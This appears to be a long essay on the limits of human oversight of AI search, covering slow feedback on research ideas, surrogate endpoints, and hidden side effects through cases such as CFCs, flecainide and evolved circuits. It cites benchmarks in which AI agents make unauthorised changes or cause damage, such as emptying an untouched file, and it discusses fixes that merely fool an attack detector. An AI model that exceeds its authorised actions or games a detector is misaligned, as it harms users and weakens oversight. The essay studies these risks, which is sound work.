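Developers who check one option at a time get about 2.6 million results in five years if each check takes a minute, but only one if each check takes five years. Running a hundred five-year projects at once yields a hundred results, but nobody can use the result of one project to choose another. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) make the same point about AI experiments in *TasteVal*. A longer run allows more rounds of learning, while more hardware only allows more experiments in each round.

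Suppose the overseer approves one option a week, and each round of results removes a tenth of her remaining judging error. After $k$ rounds, a share $0.9^k$ of the original error remains.

| | One-minute check | Five-year check |
|---|---|---|
| Possible rounds in 20 years | About 10.5 million | 4 |
| Error left after 20 years | Almost none | 66% |
| Time needed to remove 99% of the error | 44 minutes | 220 years |
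| Options approved before the first result | 1 | About 260 |

Real errors don't shrink this steadily, and some would remain after any number of rounds. But when results take five years to arrive, the overseer has to rely almost entirely on her initial judgement. That matters little if she can already tell which options will work well.

### Rating research ideas before and after the work

The best evidence on this comes from a study of research ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with text, to write one idea each for a new way of prompting language models. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 ideas on each of the same topics, of which only about 200 were distinct, and ranked them. A language model rewrote all the ideas in the same style, and 79 experts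 then wrote 298 reviews rating them without knowing where they came from.

The experts rated the AI's ideas 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, on a scale from 1 to 10. When one of the researchers picked the best of the AI's ideas by hand, the novelty score was 5.81. The experts rated the AI's ideas slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that the AI's ideas were selected from a large search, while each person supplied only one. Most of the human writers also thought of their idea on the spot. The comparison is therefore good evidence that experts approved of what the wider search found, but not that AI is more creative than people.

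Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones. They randomly assigned each researcher an idea on a topic the researcher had chosen. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on the work and wrote short papers on the results. Another panel of 58 experts wrote 181 blind reviews of these papers.

| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
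|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. An agent that chose the AI's ideas because experts rated them higher would have ended up with an overall score 0.56 points below that of the human ideas. With only 43 projects, that deficit could be due to chance, but the AI's ideas clearly lost most or all of their apparent lead.

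The fall probably happened because the ranking of the AI's ideas had favoured qualities that also impressed the experts but did little to make the ideas work. Luck in the first reviews is an unlikely explanation, because Si and colleagues did not choose the ideas for their high ratings. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed when scoring that a method would succeed. Afterwards, reviewers could see weak results and also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

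The researchers who carried out the ideas changed only details of the experiments, about three per idea. For six of the AI's ideas, they replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, which made those projects less impressive. Excluding these six did not change the conclusions.

It is less clear whether the experts could tell good ideas from bad ones within each group. The correlation between overall scores before and after the work was −0.09 for the AI's ideas and 0.16 for the human ideas. If the true correlations were that low, a wider search would gain almost nothing. But with only 24 AI ideas, a measured correlation of −0.09 is consistent with a true one from about −0.5 to 0.3, and noise in the later reviews also pulls the measured correlation towards zero. Si and colleagues' study is therefore strong evidence that experts overrated the AI's ideas as a group, but weak evidence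 about how well experts rank individual ideas.

Later studies also suggest that AI's ideas are a weak point. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) found that AI-generated economics research trailed human research by 2.23 standard deviations in idea quality and by 0.90 in execution. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six language models write more than 90,000 proposals based on AI research published through 2025, and compared them with papers from 2026. In a blind review, the proposals trailed the papers most in experts' ratings of expected success.

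This seems to contradict the earlier experts, who had expected the AI's ideas to work better than the human ones. However, the 2026 papers described ideas that researchers had already pursued and published, so most of the failures had probably been filtered out. The human ideas in the earlier study had not been filtered this way. Zhong and colleagues also checked whether the AI had found good directions that people had missed. The experts gave their lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper, which is evidence that it had not. But these ratings are also forecasts, and experts would give a low rating to a good idea that they wrongly dismissed.

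### Learning from old results

An overseer can practise on ideas whose results are already known, so she doesn't have to wait five years to improve. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained an AI judge, GPT-4.1, this way. They showed it 6,000 pairs of ideas from published papers, told it which idea in each pair had performed better, and let it search earlier literature. They then tested it on newer pairs.

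| Judge | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Majority of five experts, on 45 difficult pairs | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic, same pairs | 60.0% |
| Trained AI judge, same pairs | 64.4% |
| Trained AI judge, on all 1,585 test pairs | 77.0% |

The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair and did no better than guessing. To see what these figures mean for a search, suppose that quality and ratings follow the normal model with correlation $r$. The chance of picking the better of two random ideas is then

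$$A = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

An accuracy of 64.4% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44, and so to about 44% of a perfect judge's gain. An accuracy of 77% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.75. These conversions are rough because the pairs came from published papers and were not drawn at random.

Wen and colleagues also tested their judge on the ideas that researchers had carried out for Si's team, each paired with a standard method. The judge was right on 63.6% of 33 pairs, but random guessing would do at least as well about one time in twelve. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) supports the approach, reporting that small models trained on past results can beat frontier models at such comparisons. But published papers rarely describe ideas that failed outright, so a judge trained on them might be worse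 at recognising those ideas.

Frontier models can now make useful predictions without such training, at least for small experiments. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) collected 288 AI-written ideas for changing a machine learning program and measured each one's effect. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 82% of the ideas. Its predictions explained 49% of the variation in results, a correlation of 0.7, so in the normal model the idea it ranked highest would yield roughly 70% of the gain from the best one. For Kimi K3, the weakest of the five models, the figure was 36%.

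These results probably overstate how well the models would choose among serious proposals. Bansal and colleagues asked that half of the ideas make the program worse, and telling those ideas from intended improvements is easier than ranking ideas that are all meant to help.

More thinking time doesn't always improve a forecast. It did seem to help Opus 5.5, which explained only 35% of the variation at its lowest reasoning setting. But in *rTaste* (2026), AI agents that read and searched on their own to forecast the results of experiments they had designed did not do measurably better than the same model given only the original paper and the plans. An overseer who considers a proposal for hours, as Christiano suggests, may likewise gain little if the missing information can only come from an experiment that nobody has run.

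### Knowing which results are predictable

An overseer who forecasts poorly can still be useful if she knows when to trust her forecasts. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 405 questions about the findings of recently published experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Experts answered about 20% correctly, and the AI models between 14% and 26%. The experts also rated how predictable each result was without doing the experiment. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time however predictable they rated the result.

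Suppose, to simplify, that experts sorted every question into two groups, and their accuracy was 5% in one and 80% in the other. If their overall accuracy were 20%, a fifth of the questions would be in the predictable group. An overseer could approve proposals in that group with some confidence and ask for a small trial of the rest.

This is a practical version of the cautious rating that subtracts the overseer's uncertainty, but it has a drawback in research. An experiment teaches people little if they already know how it will turn out, so an agent that avoids unpredictable results would avoid many of the experiments most worth doing. The overseer would have to rate some proposals for what they could teach her, even when she can't predict whether they will succeed.

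### When research results come back quickly

Some research produces results quickly. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, let AI models propose changes to how a small language model is trained, ran the experiments automatically, and gave the models the results before the next round. Within ten rounds, the search raised a model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 48.0% to 69.4%, just above the 68.8% achieved by the best student on a Stanford course. On another task it cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the human record was 2.1 minutes. In a field where each round of experiments takes five years, ten rounds would take fifty years.

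When Si and colleagues used these quick results as a reward to train the model that proposed the ideas, its average idea improved but its best idea did not. The model had settled on a few simple changes that reliably worked. For discovery, one excellent idea is worth more than many decent ones, so rewarding average results can be the wrong incentive even when every result is accurate.

Jaffe and Sherburn compared AI models with 24 human experts at choosing experiments. A separate AI model ran the experiments for both. Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing time as the best expert on each task to reach the same score. But scoring a result typically took under ten minutes. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores and the scoring method from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, and its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The experts in that comparison had seen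 their scores, and with so few tasks the drop could be chance. If the drop is real, skill at choosing experiments with quick feedback may be weak evidence of skill at choosing a five-year research programme.

### Drug candidates

In medicine, the early checks are much cheaper than the late ones. A computer can estimate how well millions of molecules would bind to a protein involved in a disease. Laboratory tests can show within weeks whether the most promising ones bind and whether they poison cells. The first trials in people are small and mainly test safety. Only the larger, later trials reliably show whether a drug helps patients. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved.

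An AI that designs molecules can do very well on early tests and still produce mostly failures. Suppose that 10% of candidates really work, and that an early test passes 80% of those and 30% of the rest. About 23% of the candidates that pass will work, which is more than double the original rate, but more than three quarters will still fail.

Rentosertib, an AI-designed drug for a disease that scars the lungs, has had encouraging early results. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. In a trial published in 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. On average, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. But each group had only 17 or 18 patients, and the trial mainly tested safety. It was also too short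 to show whether the drug helps people live longer.

Drug testing proceeds in stages, so an overseer can approve a small trial first, as the clinic manager could with the shared queue. But a good drug that looks unpromising in the laboratory will never reach the trial that would have shown its value.

### Early indicators

Lung capacity after 12 weeks is an early indicator, a quick measure that stands in for a slow result. Medical researchers call this kind of measure a surrogate endpoint. An overseer can use early indicators to learn in months rather than years, if the indicators predict what she ultimately cares about.

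Suppose an indicator has a correlation of $\rho$ with the final result, and the overseer's ratings have a correlation of $q$ with the indicator. If her ratings are related to the final result only through the indicator, their correlation with that result is $q\rho$. For example, if she has learned from quick feedback to predict the indicator well ($q = 0.9$) and $\rho = 0.5$, her ratings have a correlation of 0.45 with the final result, well above the 0.2 she might manage by forecasting it directly.

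Researchers test an indicator by comparing many trials, to see whether treatments that improved the indicator more also improved the final result more. Checking whether the two were correlated among past patients is simpler, but even a high correlation is not enough, because patients with a better reading may live longer because they were healthier to begin with. In that case, a drug that improves the reading may do nothing for survival. Even a plausible indicator can mislead researchers badly, as when drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats turned out to increase deaths.

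Past cases can't show whether an indicator will still predict final results when an agent searches for high scores on it, so developers should also track some of the agent's own top-scoring options until their results arrive. This means waiting out the delay they were trying to avoid, but they can keep using the indicator in the meantime.

*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) tested whether an AI judge's ratings of research ideas predict their later success. Two systems proposed 100 ideas each, but only one first searched existing papers, all published before June 2023. Jiang then looked for similar papers from the following 30 months and scored each idea by the citations and publication venue of its most successful match. The AI judge rated the two systems almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10, but the ideas from the system that searched the literature scored 2.5 times as high on Jiang's measure.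 Among those ideas, the ones the judge rated as more novel tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.29.

The measure itself partly produces that result. An idea that nobody else had scores zero, however good it is, and novel ideas are the least likely to have a match. Citations are themselves an early indicator, since a paper can be popular for two years and then prove wrong. Jiang has good evidence that the judge's opinion doesn't predict which topics other researchers will pursue, but this doesn't show whether the judge can tell which ideas are valuable.

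### Ideas that change the standard

Waiting for results also helps only if somebody will know how to measure them. In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) distinguish between results that take a long time to check and results that nobody yet knows how to check. A drug may need years of trials, but researchers know in advance what would count as success. With a new concept such as entropy or the gene, much of the value lies in questions that people could not ask before they had it. Cao and Yang argue that no fixed standard can reliably estimate that value in advance.

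They also propose a condition for when a new concept $\pi$ is worth having. Let $L(f)$ be the length of the shortest solution to problem $f$ that can be found with a given amount of searching, and $L'(f)$ the length once the concept is available. If stating the concept takes length $L(\pi)$, it pays for itself across a family of problems $F$ when

$$L(\pi) + \sum_{f \in F} L'(f) < \sum_{f \in F} L(f).$$

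The concept should also bring some problems within reach that were out of reach before.

Suppose a definition takes 50 lines and shortens every proof that uses it by four lines. If mathematicians know of ten such proofs, the definition adds ten more lines than it removes, and an overseer could reasonably reject it. If it later turns out to be useful in 200 proofs, it removes 750 more lines than it adds. The overseer would have judged the ten known proofs correctly but used too short a list of problems, and the other 190 proofs might not exist until somebody adopts the definition.

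Learning from outcomes has this problem too, because a reward for solving today's problems would also reject the definition, however accurately it measured success. Cao and Yang suggest keeping some apparently useless concepts, much as many researchers follow their own curiosity and the field learns later which of them were right. An overseer could approve a budget for such exploration without being able to rate what it produces. But their examples are all concepts that succeeded. Most ideas that look useless probably are, and they offer no way to tell how large the budget should be.

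The argument also doesn't apply to every new concept. Many solve an existing problem too, and an overseer can approve them for that reason alone. She will undervalue them, but the agent loses nothing as long as she still rates them above the alternatives.

### Testing overseers on late results

Funders already have records of how experts rated old proposals and what became of them. But the proposals that experts rejected usually went no further, so nobody knows how many would have succeeded. New tests on old proposals could also be skewed, because experts and AI models may already know the results.

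A better test would start now and fund ideas across the whole range of ratings, choosing at random within each rating band. Each overseer would first propose an idea of her own, then rate it alongside an agent's ideas without knowing which was which. She would also say how predictable each result was. Researchers who didn't know the ratings would carry out the ideas, and other experts would score the results after one year and again after five. The one-year scores would show which early indicators are reliable.

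Such a test would need about 194 ideas to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 between ratings and results. If each idea took 103 hours, as in the experiment by Si and colleagues, the test would take about 20,000 hours of work, or ten years for one person. Longer projects would take far more work, but research funders already spend much larger amounts on proposals that people have to rate in advance.

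The most important result would be the agent's margin over the overseers after five years. The test should measure this for agents that had searched through ten, a hundred and a thousand ideas. If the margin grew with wider search, overseers would be recognising value that only appears later. If the agent's ideas did better than the overseers' after one year but worse by the fifth, both the overseers' judgement and the early indicator would have been biased towards ideas that merely looked good early on.

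## New options with visible benefits and hidden side effects

Even a five-year trial measures only what its designers thought to measure. An overseer may be able to confirm an option's expected benefit without knowing what else the option does. The clinic manager could time the queue every day and see that automated triage saved 31 minutes, without knowing that a patient it had sent to the back of the queue gave up and went home with a heart attack. This is a side effect, a consequence the judge was not checking for. The unnoticed flaws in refrigerators and desks that Wentworth describes are mild examples. Wider search can make the problem worse if the plans with the largest visible benefits also tend to do the most hidden damage.

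### Agents that finish the task and do something else

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often AI agents doing office work achieve the user's goal but also make changes the user didn't authorise. Eleven language models carried out 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers compared the changes the model made with a list of those the user had authorised. The models achieved the user's goal in 89.2% of runs, but 12.8% of those successful runs included an unauthorised change. For example, a model asked to reply to a customer might also comment on an internal ticket. Many of these cases involved ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question before acting. When the request was clear, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

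*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) looked for actual damage in coding tasks. In one task, the user wanted a script that would add the contents of one file to another, without adding them again if it ran twice. An agent met this requirement by emptying the first file, which the user had not asked it to touch. The agents tested completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the harm each task was designed to reveal.

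Chen and colleagues searched for small wording changes that led weaker models to cause harm, and kept 150 of the 1,046 cases they found, so the 37% is not an estimate of how often ordinary tasks go wrong. But the stronger agents often caused the same harm, and a test of whether the task was complete would have missed it.

### Understanding a plan and searching for one

A person's own plans can have side effects too, so approving an agent's plans isn't obviously riskier. The computer engineer Wei Dai raised this point when discussing Christiano's post on reward engineering, which is about how an overseer should score an agent's actions. Dai suggested that the overseer could ask herself how much she would approve of an action if she had thought of it. She would sometimes approve actions with bad consequences she hadn't foreseen, but Dai asked whether she wouldn't also do this if she made the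 decisions alone.

Christiano answered that it wouldn't, because people who make sophisticated decisions understand why those decisions work. He allowed that somebody might be an exception if they found a great action by luck or by running a very powerful search. He considered such a search dangerous for the same reason as an agent's search.

When the clinic manager makes her own plans, she starts from something she understands, such as patients forgetting their appointments, and works out that reminders would help. A search for ways to shorten the wait accepts anything that works, including turning away patients who take a long time to treat. Both plans shorten the wait, but she is much more likely to foresee the side effects of the reminders.

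Dai was not fully convinced because, as Christiano accepts, people also rely on things that have worked before without knowing why. Someone defending a computer network might try various fixes and keep whichever one stopped the attack detector's alerts, even if it had only hidden the attack.

Dai is right that people don't always understand their own decisions, but the amount of searching still matters. Suppose one fix in 10,000 fools the detector. A person who tries five fixes has a 0.05% chance of finding one that does, while an agent that tries a million will find about a hundred. Christiano's argument is therefore about how people and agents find their plans, and it applies equally to a person who uses a powerful search.

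It also doesn't give the overseer a simple rule for which actions to accept. Christiano pointed out that she can't just accept the ones she understands, because almost any action has some consequences she understands and others she doesn't.

### When more benefit brings more harm

Let $B$ be a candidate's visible benefit and $H$ the harm that the overseer doesn't see, both measured in standard deviations from the average candidate. If one unit of harm cancels $c$ units of benefit, the candidate's value is

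$$V = B - cH.$$

Suppose that $B$ and $H$ are jointly normal with correlation $r$, and that the agent picks the candidate with the highest $B$ out of $n$. The winner's expected benefit is then $M_n$, the expected maximum from the earlier model of best-of-n selection. By the same reasoning as in that model, its expected harm is $rM_n$, so its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[V_w] = M_n - c\,rM_n = (1-cr)M_n.$$

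Wider search raises $M_n$, which helps if $cr$ is below 1 and hurts if $cr$ is above 1. The table shows the winner's expected value when $c = 3$.

| Candidates | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.2$ | $r = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.62 | −0.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.30 | −0.65 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.54 | −0.77 |

With 1,000 candidates and $r = 0.4$, the winner's benefit is 3.24 standard deviations above average and its harm is 1.30 above average. Because harm counts three times as much, the winner's expected value is about −0.65, so a random candidate would be better on average. The overseer would have no warning, because the winner's visible benefit keeps rising as the search widens.

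Even a small correlation can matter if the harm is serious. If $c = 10$, wider search makes matters worse when $r$ exceeds 0.1. But the correlation can also be negative. For example, plans that remove unnecessary paperwork might save time and reduce mistakes, in which case a wider search for time savings would reduce the expected harm.

If $r = 0$, wider search doesn't raise expected harm, so the winner's expected harm is the same as the average candidate's. But the average untested plan may do a fair amount of damage, and the winner's actual harm could be far above average. With 1,000 candidates and $c = 3$, there is about a 14% chance that the winner's harm outweighs its extra benefit and leaves it worse than an average candidate. A plan the clinic has used for ten years has a safety record that helps the manager judge its harm, but the new plan has none.

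*Task Success Is Not Enough* offers a little evidence about $r$. Across its eleven models, the correlation between how often a model achieved the goal and how often it made unauthorised changes was about 0.07. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 achieved the goal in 87.6% and 88.1% of runs, but made unauthorised changes in 23.9% and 7.5%. Eleven models are too few to estimate a correlation well, and choosing between models is different from choosing between plans. Still, these results don't suggest that achieving the goal more often has to mean making more unauthorised changes.

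### Drugs that steadied the heartbeat and raised deaths

Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and those with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors tried to protect these patients with drugs that suppressed the extra beats. A heart monitor could easily confirm that a drug was suppressing them. *Effect of Flecainide in Idiopathic Premature Ventricular Contractions and the Induced Cardiomyopathy* describes a 1983 study of 35 patients, in which one dose of flecainide suppressed all the extra beats for between an hour and a day, with minimal side effects.

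US regulators approved flecainide in 1985 for a rhythm disorder more dangerous than extra heartbeats. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, there was already evidence that the drug could cause abnormal rhythms, especially in people with heart disease. In 1987 researchers began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test whether suppressing extra beats after a heart attack prevented sudden death. They first gave patients the drugs, then ran the comparison on those whose extra beats had decreased, so the visible benefit was established before the comparison began.

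The researchers randomly assigned 755 patients to flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, and 743 to a placebo. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that they stopped this part of the trial after an average of ten months because patients taking the drugs were dying at 2.5 times the rate of those taking the placebo. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.6 to 4.5, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. A third drug also failed, and researchers stopped testing it in 1992.

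The earlier study of 35 patients had almost no chance of detecting this. Suppose a drug causes five extra deaths per hundred patients over ten months. Researchers who watched 35 patients for a day each would expect about 0.006 extra deaths. Even a doctor who treated 20 patients with the drug for ten months would see only about one extra death on average, and would have little reason to blame the drug because the patients were already ill.

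CAST also shows a limit to Christiano's argument, because people can understand why a plan produces its benefit without knowing everything else it will do. Pharmacologists knew that these drugs suppressed extra beats by blocking the flow of sodium into heart cells, but they didn't know that the drugs would do more harm than good in hearts damaged by a heart attack.

### A refrigerant that was safe to breathe

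In the 1920s, refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison people if they leaked. In 1928 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors looked for a stable, non-toxic, non-flammable replacement that boiled at the right temperature. They chose a family of compounds called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). In 1930 Midgley demonstrated their safety by inhaling some and using it to blow out a candle.

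The demonstration was accurate but incomplete. CFCs are so stable that they reach the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys the ozone that protects life from that light. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of this in 1974, 46 years after Midgley's discovery. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone levels over Antarctica had fallen by about a third.

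Governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987, but some of these gases stay in the air for a century, so scientists don't expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover to its 1980 level until about 2066.

CFCs show why $r$ might be positive. Their benefit was real, since the gases they replaced had killed people. But the stability that made them safe in a kitchen also allowed them to reach the ozone layer, so a search that rewarded stability would have favoured the more damaging compounds.

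### A circuit that nobody designed

Chemists knew roughly why flecainide and CFCs worked, but in 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used a search to produce an electronic circuit he couldn't explain. He wanted a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, using 100 cells of a reconfigurable chip and no clock. A computer program began with 50 random circuits, scored each on the real chip, and repeatedly combined and altered the best. After about 5,000 generations, or 250,000 tests, it produced a circuit that worked almost perfectly.

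The circuit used fewer than 40 of the cells. Some of these had no wiring through which they could have affected the output, but the circuit worked less well when Thompson disabled them. It also worked less well on another part of the same chip, or outside the temperature range in which it had evolved. The search had apparently exploited physical quirks of that piece of silicon.

Nobody was hurt, but the hidden side effect was that the circuit was unreliable outside the laboratory. Of the three cases, this one supports Christiano's argument most clearly. An engineer who builds a circuit from standard parts knows roughly what temperatures it can stand, because the manufacturers test and rate the parts. Thompson could confirm that his circuit distinguished the tones, but he had no such basis for predicting when it would fail. Similarly, in 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, also at Sussex, tried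 to evolve a circuit that generated a regular signal, but some of their circuits instead acted as radios and picked up signals from nearby computers.

### Penalising changes to the environment

One response is to make the agent pay for disturbing its surroundings, so that nobody has to list every possible harm. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a total reward of

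$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for the task and $d$ measures how far the situation $s_{t+1}$ has moved from a baseline $s'_{t+1}$. The designer chooses $\beta$, the weight on the penalty. An overseer could subtract the same kind of penalty from her ratings.

Their measure, relative reachability, counts the situations the agent has put out of reach. Let $R(s;x)$ be 1 if the agent can get from situation $s$ to situation $x$, and 0 otherwise. With $N$ possible situations,

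$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big).$$

Suppose a room contains three vases. Each can be whole or broken, so there are eight possible situations, and the agent can reach all eight while the vases are whole. If it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach four of the situations, and the penalty is 4/8. If it breaks all three, it can no longer reach seven, and the penalty is 7/8. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can restore the baseline, gives a penalty of 1 in both cases, so after breaking one vase the agent has no reason to spare the others.

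The choice of baseline can also create bad incentives. If the baseline is the starting situation, the agent may try to stop other people from changing anything. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simple grid worlds, an agent took sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened without the agent, the agent may undo its own good work. In another grid world, an agent earned its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put it back so that it would break as it would have anyway.

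Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, simulating the consequences of both. But doing nothing isn't always a sensible baseline. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing would crash the car, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in it.

The penalty is also hard to calculate outside simple grid worlds, because the exact method compares every possible pair of situations and requires a simulator. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a more complex test environment, concluded that such penalties needed more research before use in large, changing environments.

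A penalty can help when the agent foresees damage that the overseer wouldn't think to ask about, but it can't cover damage that the agent also fails to foresee. An agent designing refrigerants in 1928 with the chemistry of the time would not have penalized CFCs for destroying ozone.

Some good options require large changes, and a penalty that is too heavy would rule them out. Suppose one clinic plan saves 31 minutes and has a penalty of 10, while another saves 24 minutes and has a penalty of 2. The agent would choose the second plan, which scores 22 against 21. If the first plan's larger changes were harmless, the clinic would lose seven minutes of savings without preventing any harm. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) goes further by ranking caution about irreversible effects strictly above the task, so that no benefit, however large, can justify even a slightly greater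 impact. The paper also proves that an agent can remain fully responsive to human control without doing any good overall.

### Small and reversible trials

A trial can reveal harms that nobody predicted, but only if it is large enough and records the right outcomes. Suppose 3% of patients normally die during the study period and a drug doubles this to 6%. Researchers need about 750 patients in each group, close to the size of CAST, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the drug raises deaths to only 3.1%, they need about 460,000 in each group. Such a drug would still cause 1,000 extra deaths per million people who took it.

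Some harms don't appear in a small trial, however long it runs. A few hundred refrigerators would never have measurably thinned the ozone layer, and the people who used them would have been no worse off than anyone else. Trials are most useful when the harm affects the participants, appears quickly and stops when the trial does.

Trials also delay the benefits of good options. If a group of ten clinics tries a new plan at one clinic for a year, patients at the other nine go without it. Those patients also avoid the harm if the plan is bad, so the trial limits the gain and the loss in the same proportion. The delay is usually worthwhile when the possible harm is much larger than the benefit. But a small trial can lead the group to reject a good plan that only works at full scale. A shared booking system, for example, might help a great deal once all ten clinics use it but show no benefit in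 a trial at one, because its value comes from sending patients to whichever clinic has a free appointment.

### Searching separately for harms

The overseer can also ask a separate team or AI system to look for harms, and reward it only for finding them. In the model of benefit and harm, even a mediocre search for harms makes a large difference. Suppose a team gives each plan a harm score $\hat H$, in standard deviations, which has a correlation of 0.5 with the true harm and whose errors are unrelated to the benefit. With $c = 3$ and $r = 0.4$, the best estimate of a plan's value is then

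$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid B,\hat H] \approx 0.06B - 1.31\hat H.$$

Choosing the plan with the highest estimate out of 1,000 gives an expected value of 4.2, compared with −0.65 when the agent considers only the visible benefit. But the chosen plan's visible benefit is about half a standard deviation below average. Almost all of the improvement comes from avoiding harm, and many of the plans with the largest visible benefits are rejected, including some that would have been harmless.

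The calculation assumes that the harm score reflects every important kind of harm. Chen and colleagues wrote a test for one harm in each task, so an agent could pass by causing a different one. *Task Success Is Not Enough* avoids this by listing what the agent may change and flagging everything else. This method can catch damage nobody imagined, although it also flags harmless extra help. It can't catch harm from an authorised action, so if the manager has authorised automated triage, its mistakes with urgent patients won't count as violations.

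A separate team is most useful when it has knowledge that the plan's designers lack. Midgley's colleagues could have spent years testing refrigerators without learning about the ozone layer, whereas an atmospheric chemist might have asked where the gas would end up. But the relevant chemistry wasn't well understood in 1928, so a search for harms then might well have found nothing.

### Preferring familiar options

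If the overseer can't find out what a new option does, she can stick with one that has a safety record. Suppose a familiar plan has a benefit one standard deviation above average and is known to do average harm, so its value is 1. With $c = 3$, the best-looking of 1,000 new plans has a higher expected value only if

$$(1-3r)\times 3.24 > 1,$$

which means that $r$ must be below about 0.23. At $r = 0.4$, staying with the familiar plan avoids an expected loss of 1.65. At $r = 0$, it gives up an expected gain of 2.24. The manager is unlikely to know $r$ this precisely, so she may have to decide based on how bad the hidden harm could be.

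Long use doesn't always show that an option is safe. Doctors had prescribed drugs to suppress extra heartbeats for years before the CAST trial, but without a comparison group they couldn't see that some of these drugs were killing people. Familiar options can also have serious harms that people have come to accept. A manufacturer that refused to adopt new refrigerants in 1930 would have avoided damaging the ozone layer but kept selling refrigerators that could poison their owners.

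Caution can also spread well beyond the evidence for it. After CAST, guidelines warned against flecainide and related drugs for people with many other kinds of heart disease the trial had not studied. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that this happened mainly because later trials excluded these patients, not because large studies had found that the drugs harmed them. The exclusions also kept researchers from learning whether the drugs were safe for these patients.

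Some of these patients may have missed a useful treatment. *Effect of Flecainide in Idiopathic Premature Ventricular Contractions and the Induced Cardiomyopathy* cites a review of 348 patients' records that found no increase in deaths with flecainide. That is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because doctors may have given the drug to the patients they expected to tolerate it best. Only a new trial could settle the question, and somebody would have to approve giving the drug to patients for whom the guidelines rule it out.
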